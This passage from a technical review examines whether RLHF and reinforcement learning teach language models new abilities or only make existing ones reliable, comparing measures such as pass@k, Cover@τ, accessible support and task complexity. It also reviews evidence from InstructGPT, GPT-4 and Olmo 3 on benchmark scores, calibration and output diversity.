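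Paul Christiano, who worked on both studies, later wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that imitation learning "works nearly as well" and that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behaviour compared with other kinds of training. He was judging the language models of the time, which leaves open what longer training with better rewards could do.

### How one update prepares the next

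The formula for the ideal result of RLHF depends only on the reference model, the reward and the strength of the KL penalty. Real training gets there, if it gets there at all, through a long series of small updates, and each update changes the answers available to the next. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the standard update, which moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

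$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change in the weights that would most quickly make answer $y$ more likely. The advantage $A(x,y)$ measures how much better that answer did than a baseline. Training makes the answer more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

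One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws several answers to the same prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. After the update, the model is a little more likely to answer correctly, so the next eight answers are a little more likely to include two correct ones. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this process "rich-get-richer".

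The answers $y$ come from the current model $\pi_\theta$, not from the model that training started with, so the chance of sampling a good answer can rise during training. If we only filter the reference model's answers, that chance stays the same on every draw.

Suppose a task takes five steps, and the model gets each step right with probability 0.05, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability $0.05^5$, or about 3 times in 10 million. Now suppose training rewards each step separately until the model gets each one right with probability 0.9.

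| Steps learned | Chance of completing the task | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003% | 3.2 million |
| 1 | 0.0006% | 178,000 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 9,900 |
| 3 | 0.18% | 550 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 30 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.7 |

In a million attempts, the original model would have only a 27% chance of succeeding even once. The trained model succeeds on its first attempt more than half the time. No stage of the training needed a one-in-a-million event, because the model got any given step right about once in 20 tries. Once it has learned three or four steps, a reward for the final result alone might be enough for it to learn the rest.

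A supporter of the selection view can reply that the model could already take every step and that training only made it reliable. That's true of this example, but it defines "existing ability" so broadly that a beginner who can press every piano key would already have the ability to play a sonata.

Updates from different tasks can also build on one another, since they all change the same weights. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model, in which a way of reasoning that starts out rare can dominate after training if the training tasks are varied enough. That reasoning is about how to get reward, and developers might not want a model to learn it.

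### When no attempt succeeds

All of this depends on the model sometimes earning a reward. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, the average reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the reward has no effect on the weights. Long tasks make this more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps.

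*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that differed in how often they produced a particular film quotation. A model earned a reward only if its answer contained the exact quotation.

| Model | Produced the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
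| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation and so never earned a reward. The models differ in other ways too, but after the researchers taught Qwen3-8B to produce the quotation 43% of the time, the same training raised that rate to 100%. This need for some initial success is a serious objection to the case that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities. Defenders of that case have several replies, all of which involve giving the model something to learn from before it can complete the whole task.

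### Partial credit

A reward can score some wrong answers higher than others. Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B more when its answer needed fewer edits to match a target quotation. The model then produced the quotation nearly 50% of the time, instead of 10%.

They also tried a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and they share one pair, so the answer is 117. A model can get some of these steps right and still give the wrong total. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training and 10.2% of the time after training with a reward for only the final answer. When another language model gave credit for each of five parts of the solution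 during training, Qwen solved it 92.2% of the time. Some of Qwen's correct solutions combined the parts differently from the reference solution.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the starting model. Their mathematical result doesn't quite show that, because the starting model already succeeded in five of 128 attempts (3.9%). Partial credit made a rare success common very efficiently. When the researchers first suppressed the correct answer to 0%, partial credit taught the model some of the intermediate steps, but the model still never reached the answer. The researchers also trained and tested the model on the same problem, and the people who designed the reward knew the solution.

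Human feedback can provide partial credit without anyone designing it, because a person can usually say which of two failures is better. Christiano and colleagues saw this in their 2017 experiments with Enduro, a racing game in which random play rarely overtakes another car. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the network trained on their preferences outperformed one trained on the game's real score. This only works where people can recognise progress, which is much easier in a racing game than in research mathematics.

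Partial credit helps less when it depends on eventual success. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a map with ten branches, each ten points long, and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model never found a correct path. The researchers tried two methods that score each step by whether it improves the chance of finishing correctly. One estimated that chance from the model's own attempts and gave no signal, because every attempt failed regardless of the step taken. The other could use a stronger model to finish the attempts, which produced a signal, but the model in training often ended up repeating characters or words. A method that encourages varied answers also failed.

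### Easier tasks first

Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded by adding easier maps to the training data without changing the algorithm. With an equal share of maps that had five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the large ones. They also report that a model trained only on the smaller maps reached about 65% accuracy on the large ones. The training data contained no worked solutions, so the model developed its method from rewards for correct paths.

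Training on easier maps helped only if those maps were hard enough. On maps with two branches of five points, the model learned to check two branches and then guess. On maps with five branches of two points, it learned to look the answer up directly and showed no sign of backtracking on larger maps. Neither habit helped on maps with ten branches of ten points. Training on a mix of all the sizes worked, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which difficulty is right.

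Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the model learned reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and then going back to try another. It could then choose from a few useful moves instead of all possible strings of tokens, which makes success on a large map far more likely. This is some of the best evidence that reward alone can take a language model from no observed success to frequent success. But it comes from one small model on an artificial puzzle, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the approach extends to mathematics or programming.

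Another approach, used in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), is to have a teacher guide the model on a small number of problems just beyond its reach. With this help, some attempts succeed, and reinforcement learning can build on them. The new reasoning then comes partly from the teacher, not from the reward alone.

### Search and tools

A model can also look for a success in better ways than repeating its usual attempts. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues for rewarding a model when it tries something truly new, but leaves open which exploration methods from other areas of reinforcement learning will work at the scale of modern language models.

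Tools can make the search much shorter. In the five-step example, suppose a program checks each step as soon as the model takes it, and the model retries until the step is right. Each step takes 20 tries on average, so the whole task takes about 100 tries, compared with 3.2 million when the program checks only the final result. Running code or checking a formal proof can sometimes provide this kind of feedback.

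Such a search doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't by itself teach the model anything. But training can reward the successful attempts the search finds, and the model may then need less searching next time. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Its search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the network learned to choose them.

### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

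In 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades or longer. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He found it working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers. No readable version exists, and Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). By October, however, experts had come to understand an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann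 hypothesis, according to *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

These results rule out the crudest version of the selection view, that a language model can only return what people have already worked out, but they don't rule out the more careful version. A new proof can be a very long combination of familiar steps, and a base model might give each step a reasonable probability. Nobody would find a 17-million-line proof by sampling the whole text and checking it at the end, so the system around the model matters a great deal.

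Alpöge worked with Claude himself. According to Jack Clark's newsletter, the company Physical Superintelligence instead used a research system, built around an unreleased Anthropic model, to resolve the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing open since 2008. It is hard to say how much reinforcement learning contributed to that result, because pretraining, post-training, search, proof checking and human guidance could all have played a part. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major recent gains in capability to greater spending on reinforcement learning, but other parts of AI systems were improving at the same time.

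A fair test would run the model from before reinforcement learning in the same system, with the same tools and computing budget. If it also found the proofs, reinforcement learning could at most have reduced the computation needed to find them. If it failed, that would be strong evidence that reinforcement learning had added something. It would not necessarily show that human feedback had, because a proof checker can supply the reward without human preferences.

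## What should count as a new capability

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts before training and 90% afterwards. Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the ability is new. One might say that training made an existing ability reliable, while the other might say that a model that fails 98% of the time can't solve the problem, so training added the ability.

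Li and Liu use "capability elicitation" for training that makes a model produce more reliably what it could already produce, and "capability creation" for training that makes it able to produce new behaviour. Neither term depends on the algorithm, since supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either. What a model "could already produce" is hard to define. Researchers have defined it in at least four ways, and the choice of definition often determines whether a capability counts as new.

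### Any probability above zero

The loosest criterion counts an answer as available if the model gives it any probability at all. A language model computes a score $s_i$ for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If a capability counts as new only when the model had zero probability of producing it before training, then training can never add one. Language models compute probabilities with exponentials, which are never zero, so every text has some probability. Even an untrained network would count as already having every capability, although one that picks evenly from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would produce a particular 100-token answer only about once in 10<sup>511</sup> attempts.

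In practice, the criterion also depends on the sampling cutoff. Many researchers use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, often those that together make up 95% of the probability, and gives every other token a probability of zero. Changing the cutoff can therefore change which answers the model can produce, without any training.

### Success within k attempts

A more practical criterion gives the model a fixed number of attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

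$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A success rate of 2% becomes about 73% at 64 attempts.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers have to estimate it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew $n = 200$ answers per problem from Codex, OpenAI's model for writing programs, and counted the number $c$ that passed all the tests. They then calculated

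$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With 4 correct answers out of 200 and $k = 64$, it is 0.21, so the estimate is 79%. Putting the observed 2% into the simpler formula gives 73%, but that formula's estimates are too low on average. If a model's true success rate were 2%, the simpler formula would average about 67% over many tests, while the estimator would average the correct 73%.

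Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. A single attempt mostly shows what a model tends to do. To measure the limit of what it can do, *AGPO* (2026) notes, researchers have widely adopted pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k this way and reported that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions at large $k$.

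A model can score well on pass@k by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values, and the starting model reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 attempts. Guessing evenly among 30 answers gives an 89% chance of being right at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 73% for a model that really does solve the problem 2% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice questions out of its pass@k tests for this reason. Programming tasks are less prone to this problem because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by accident.

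A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. By that measure, an RLVR-trained model outperformed its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. However, another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate those judgments were.

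Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model solved 25 problems at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning. The same was true of 5 of 6 problems from a harder competition, excluding one ambiguous case. The samples are small, but they make it hard to dismiss all of base models' rare successes as luck.

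The choice of $k$ is a deeper problem. Take an answer that a model produces once in a thousand attempts:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 32 | 3% |
| 1,024 | 64% |
| 8,192 | 99.97% |

Published studies have used all three limits. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts, on the grounds that a very large number gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct solution by luck. Yue and colleagues consider 1,024 attempts realistic. The same answer could therefore count as new in one study but not in another. The result also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

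Dragoi and colleagues propose measuring reliability directly. Their Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model gets right at least a fraction $\tau$ of the time. Suppose one model has a 50% chance on every problem, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At ten attempts the first is close to 100% and the second still at 50%, but if the requirement is 80% reliability, the first scores zero and the second 50%. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ:

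$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

As $k$ grows, pass@$k$ puts almost all its weight on success rates near zero. In one set of mathematics tests, RLVR with GRPO increased the share of problems solved at least 20% of the time from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share solved at least 80% of the time from 1.1% to 12.0%.

Cover@τ is more useful to someone who needs a dependable model, but it can't settle the dispute about capabilities. Elicitation is by definition a gain in reliability, so a high $\tau$ would make any successful elicitation look like a new ability.

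All these measures also need a way to tell which answers are correct. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k describes a system in which an oracle picks the best of $k$ answers. That suits programming and mathematics, but much of what RLHF trains, such as tone or summary quality, has no correct answer. A researcher would first have to decide how good an answer must be to count as a success.

### What a model can practically reach

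Li and Liu's criterion is "accessible support", meaning everything a model can practically produce within limits on sampling, search and training. It resembles pass@k with a budget, but it also depends on how the model reaches an answer. They distinguish four regimes.

**Demonstration-covered elicitation** concerns behaviour that the model already produces often and the training data covers well. For example, a model that usually answers in the requested format learns to do so every time. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training should have similar effects here, since both only make an existing behaviour more consistent.

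**Tail reweighting** makes rare successes common, such as a correct solution that a model finds once in fifty attempts. Benchmark scores can jump, and reinforcement learning can easily beat ordinary fine-tuning, because the reward picks out rare successes that the written examples used in fine-tuning may not include. Li and Liu think a fairer comparison would be to fine-tune the other model on successes selected by a checker. The main evidence for tail reweighting is that the base model produces the behaviour when given more attempts.

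**Barrier-crossing discovery** involves answers that a model can reach only through a series of unlikely steps. For example, a model may be able to write a program only by drafting part of it, running the draft, reading the error and revising. It will almost never produce that program in one go. A search that keeps promising drafts, or a reward for useful intermediate steps, changes which attempts the model makes and so can lead it to the finished program. Li and Liu count this kind of discovery as creation.

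In an **unsupported regime**, neither the training data nor the model's attempts contain the behaviour. The news events in the study by Raghavendra and colleagues are an example, until somebody supplies the facts. Li and Liu describe this regime as one where the base model gives the behaviour zero probability. A softmax model never assigns exactly zero probability, as they acknowledge elsewhere, so the regime makes sense only as a limit.

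They also answer the objection that reinforcement learning plainly creates abilities. They reply that it can take part in creating them, but that the credit belongs to the reward together with search, interaction or new information. This is a useful warning against treating every improved score as a discovery. It also makes their position hard to refute, because reinforcement learning always involves sampling, and each update changes what the model will try next. If every such change counts as a separate mechanism, reward alone could never get credit for a new ability.

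Li and Liu argue that supervised fine-tuning is only as limited as the examples it imitates, in response to others who object that imitation makes it weaker. The same loss can train a model on a contractor's hurried answers or on solutions found by a long search. An experiment that compares fine-tuning on weak examples with a reinforcement learning system that has extra tools therefore doesn't isolate the difference between the two algorithms.

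Their paper uses terms from physics, describing reward as negative energy and probable behaviours as "basins". They anticipate the objection that this is only a metaphor, and reply that the RLHF objective has the same mathematical form as free energy and that they claim nothing more. They also address the objection that they neglect how differently the two kinds of training change a model's weights, saying that this is a separate matter from which behaviours the finished model can reach. The two are less separate in barrier crossing, where the order of training can determine whether the model ever succeeds.

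The main weakness of accessible support is that it has no standard measure. Li and Liu call it a diagnostic concept with no unique estimator. Its boundary depends on the base model, the sampling method, the checker and the computing budget, so two careful researchers could disagree about whether the same result falls inside it.

### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information someone has to add to a model before it performs well. A task $T$ is a range of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score $\delta$ with the model's help:

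$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

This makes earlier arguments for the hypothesis comparable. LIMA's thousand examples, a prompt like URIAL's and a small set of extra weights can each be part of a program, and each has a length in bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the Python script and the data it contains, but not standard software libraries. They compress text with the model itself, so text to which the model assigns high probability takes very few bits.

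The models were SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 32-billion versions of Olmo 3. Most experiments used checkpoints from before midtraining, which avoids the worry that a "base" model has already practised post-training tasks. On GSM8K, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The shortest successful programs were mostly prompts, which need a script of 3,704 bits in addition to their text. If this program was one of them, the text of its prompt took only about 650 bits. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

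A program of a few hundred bytes can be enough for a good score, but the last few points need a far longer one. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs barely improved on that. The extra length needed for higher scores fits the finding of Raghavendra and colleagues that accuracy keeps rising with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be for adaptation to count as superficial, because they see no principled cut-off.

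The paper also compared models before and after post-training. The untrained Olmo 3 7B never got above 1.1% on GSM8K with any program tested. The pretrained version could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. Post-training had greatly shortened the program needed for a strong score, which is roughly what it means to make an existing ability easy to use.

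SmolLM3 fits the hypothesis less well. Before post-training, its best score on GSM8K was 58.4%, and its performance levelled off only when the program reached 50 billion bits. That is as large as the model itself, whose three billion parameters take up 48 billion bits at 16 bits each. Post-training then raised the best score to 82.8%. The gain may include something new, since none of the programs found for the pretrained model raised its score that high.

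Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. No algorithm can compute the minimum length in general, so every reported length is an upper bound. The before-and-after comparison has another problem, because both models' post-training included data related to GSM8K and to the instruction-following test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the collapse, and also ran the comparison on two other tasks to separate the effects.

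The definition also ignores how much work it takes to find a program. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning. Supervised training of 13 numbers reached only 83%. The paper suggests that the model may already have had the knowledge and only needed a change of style, such as writing longer answers. That is plausible, especially since the model had already been through post-training and may have seen similar problems. But finding the right 13 numbers took 90,000 sampled answers, from three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each.

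Measuring a task's complexity by program length also leaves out running time. Perfect Go is simple by this measure, because a short program could in principle examine every possible continuation, although no computer could finish the calculation.

A related measure looks at how much a model absorbs during training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that accuracy and loss don't cleanly separate eliciting from teaching, because a hidden ability and a missing one can look the same before training. They add up how much worse the model predicts each new training example than the finished model would predict a typical one:

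$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ is the model's surprise, in bits, at example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average surprise on new examples. Suppose two models each train on 100 yes-or-no questions, starting at 1 bit of surprise per question and ending at 0.1. A model that drops to 0.1 after five questions has absorbed 4.5 bits, while one that improves steadily over all 100 has absorbed about 45. The first pattern suggests that training only selected among abilities the model already had. So far this theory covers supervised training with idealised examples, and applying it to RLHF would take further work.

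### One experiment under four criteria

The criteria lead to different conclusions about the map experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh, in which a small model learned to solve large, ten-branch maps only after easier ones were added to the training data.

| Criterion | Was the ability new? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above zero | No | Every correct path had some probability from the start |
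| Pass@k | Yes, within the attempts made | No correct path appeared before the training on easier maps |
| Accessible support | Yes | Easier maps let the model learn steps that made the large maps reachable |
| Task complexity | Hardly any change | A few lines of Python can solve such maps without a language model |

The pass@k result would differ for a model that could copy out any branch correctly but chose among the ten at random. It would succeed on average once in ten attempts, so its pass@64 would be 99.9%. Learning to search the map properly would barely raise that score, even though the model would have gone from guessing to solving the problem.

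The task-complexity result is odd for a different reason. The measure covers the model and the program together, so if the program can do the whole task by itself, what the model has learned makes no difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restrict the superficial alignment hypothesis to tasks that are complex without a model. The map task isn't, so the experiment doesn't count against their version.

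For the dispute over whether training adds capabilities, the most workable standard is a stated number of attempts, provided that the checker rules out lucky answers and the base model gets the same tools and number of attempts as the trained one. Program length is more informative for someone worried about misuse. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability with very little data and computation, whereas teaching a model an ability it lacks takes more information.

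## What training on human preferences measurably changes

Most comparisons of models before and after RLHF take one answer per prompt from each model, then ask people which they prefer or grade the answers on a benchmark. The results mainly show what a model tends to do, so evidence about what it can do has to come from repeated attempts or from the details of the tests.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

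Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.9, so a better prompt alone closed about half of it. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't explain all of the rest, because contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model fine-tuned only this way 73% of the time.

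Much of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 came from following instructions more closely. In one hand-picked example, the prompt was a question about the purpose of a list in a short program. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, though it answered the question in about half of its attempts. InstructGPT explained the list directly, but not quite correctly. The toxicity results follow the same pattern. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to use respectful language, but was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to use offensive language.

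The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning raised this only to 27%, while the final InstructGPT reached 69%. Training could raise the score a long way without teaching the model new facts, just by making it stop repeating popular myths. A model that imitates web text will repeat these myths even if it has also learned the facts.

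On other benchmarks, scores fell. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", meaning that a model loses performance on some tasks as the price of behaving as people want. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised only | Reinforcement learning | Same, with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
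| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning over a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Some of the decline may be due to style. The reading tests measure how closely an answer's words overlap with a short reference answer, and the evaluation cut off every answer at the first line break. A model that had learned to answer in full, helpful sentences would lose points even if it understood the passage. On HellaSwag, where the model only has to give the right option the highest probability, its score fell by just three points. We can't tell from these tests how much ability the model lost.

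A stronger KL penalty didn't remove the tax. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times the usual value, didn't restore the scores and sharply reduced the reward. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, so it doesn't directly protect translation if few customers ask for translations. Pretraining text is far more varied, which is probably why mixing it in worked better.

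### GPT-4's exams

The best-known evidence that RLHF does not change a model's ability comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

The comparison is fair in one important way, because multiple-choice questions give a base model little opportunity to ramble. But because the answers are so short, it provides little evidence about tasks that need a long chain of correct steps. An average can also hide gains on some exams that cancel losses on others. OpenAI didn't disclose how it built GPT-4's training data or how it trained the model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much practice at exam-like problems the RLHF stage contained. The result is good evidence about RLHF as it was done in 2023, but only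 weak evidence about preference training in general.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Open models allow a more detailed comparison because their developers publish a version from each training stage. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for two 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Think version writes out long reasoning first. The scores in the reinforcement learning columns come from the later 3.1 release.

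| Test | Instruct: supervised | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Think: supervised | Think: DPO | Think: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Multiple choice in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 30.9 |
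| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| Chat, as judged by a model (AlpacaEval) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |

Scores on MMLU, the test most like GPT-4's exams, barely changed in either version, while mathematics and programming scores changed a great deal. In the Instruct version, DPO nearly tripled the AIME 2025 score before any reinforcement learning. So the GPT-4 result seems to hold for knowledge but not for long problems, at least when developers design the training to improve reasoning.

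However, the main part of this DPO data pairs a preferred answer from Qwen3 32B, a strong model, with a rejected answer to the same prompt from Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny one. No person chose between them. The Instruct version also used pairs that a GPT model had judged. The scores therefore show what training on comparisons can do, but training on human preferences might have different effects.

In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter development version, the model improved when it learned what distinguished better answers from worse ones, but declined when it only imitated the better answers. It averaged 70.3 across ten tests after supervised fine-tuning. More supervised training on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same answers, paired with the bad ones, raised it to 72.9.

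Ettinger and colleagues argue that this did more than make occasional successes reliable. They gave the 7-billion-parameter models up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, and the DPO model still solved more problems than the supervised one. That counts as some new ability if ability is judged by a fixed number of attempts, but 32 is a small number. If DPO raised the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 5%, the chance of solving it within 32 attempts would rise from 28% to 81%, even though the supervised model could already solve it occasionally. The preferred answers also contained a stronger model's reasoning, which people don't supply when they rank a model's own outputs.

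### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, probably because pretraining directly rewards accurate probabilities. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was much less well calibrated after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports more generally that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when a user supplies it.

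Calibration can also worsen when no human judges the answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on tasks with known answers, using either supervised fine-tuning or DPO on the same data. The preferred answers in the DPO pairs were the correct labels, and the rejected ones were random wrong labels or blanks. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The difference may come from the loss functions. Supervised training penalises a model for being surer than the data justify. But when one answer is always preferred, the DPO loss keeps falling as the model favours that answer more strongly, so training keeps pushing the model to become more certain.

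Where people disagree, RLHF has a similar effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO greatly over-represent the majority's preference. Suppose two words are equally likely under the reference model, and a share $m$ of people prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of $\log\frac{m}{1-m}$. Putting that into the ideal solution of the RLHF objective gives

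$$\frac{q^*(\text{first})}{q^*(\text{second})} = \left(\frac{m}{1-m}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 52% of people prefer the first of two words and $\beta$ is 0.02, as it was for InstructGPT, the ideal model uses that word 98% of the time. Only a $\beta$ of 1 would preserve the 52%. Real training runs move towards this ideal but stop long before reaching it.

Overconfidence is mostly a change in how a model tends to behave. If training exaggerated the model's confidence by the same factor on every subject, dividing by that factor would restore the original calibration. But if it raised confidence more on some subjects than on others, no single correction would work, and users would have lost information about when to trust the model.

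### Variety

The same formula predicts that answers will become more alike, and Robert Kirk and colleagues found this in summarisation in 2023. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in their work, RLHF with PPO increased the similarity both among a model's summaries of the same text and among its summaries of different texts.

Later work suggests that RLHF gets too much of the blame. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through each stage. They drew 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The figures are shares of the base model's variety:

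| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

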